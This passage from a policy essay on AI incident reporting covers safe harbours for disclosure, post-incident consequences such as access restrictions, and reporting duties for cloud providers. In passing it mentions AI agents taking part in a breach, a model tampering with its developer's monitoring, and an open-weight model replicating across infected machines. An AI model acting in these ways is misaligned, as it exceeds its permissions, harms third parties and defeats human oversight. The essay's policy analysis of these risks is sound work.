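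GovAI also suggests testing safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties. Boone reported that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, after OpenAI had itself disclosed its agents' part in it. The lawsuit strengthens the argument for safe harbours, because other developers may have concluded that silence is safer. But a broad safe harbour would let a company avoid responsibility for its negligence by disclosing it first. A reasonable compromise would reduce penalties for prompt reports, leave victims free to claim damages, and exclude companies that reported only after a journalist contacted them.

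The brief's final recommendation is that developers plan how to fix failures, regulators check the fixes, and the whole industry learn from them. Legislators could go further by attaching consequences to the incident report. These would come too late to prevent the first incident but could prevent another. For example, if a model has tampered with its developer's monitoring, the developer could have to restrict access to the model until an outside investigator confirms that the fix works. California's proposed AB 1 would let the state order such a suspension. In Europe, campaigners have asked the EU to use its existing powers in sequence, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

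Small open-weight models remain a problem even for this version. If someone sets Qwen3.6-27B loose on the internet, Alibaba won't see it happen, and SB 53's reporting duty probably doesn't cover a model that small. The first people to notice will probably be the owners of the infected machines, or the cloud companies that rent servers to the copies. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page already links to a portal where the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Legislators could require large cloud companies to report suspected replication by any model through the same kind of portal, and to preserve the server's records before switching it off.
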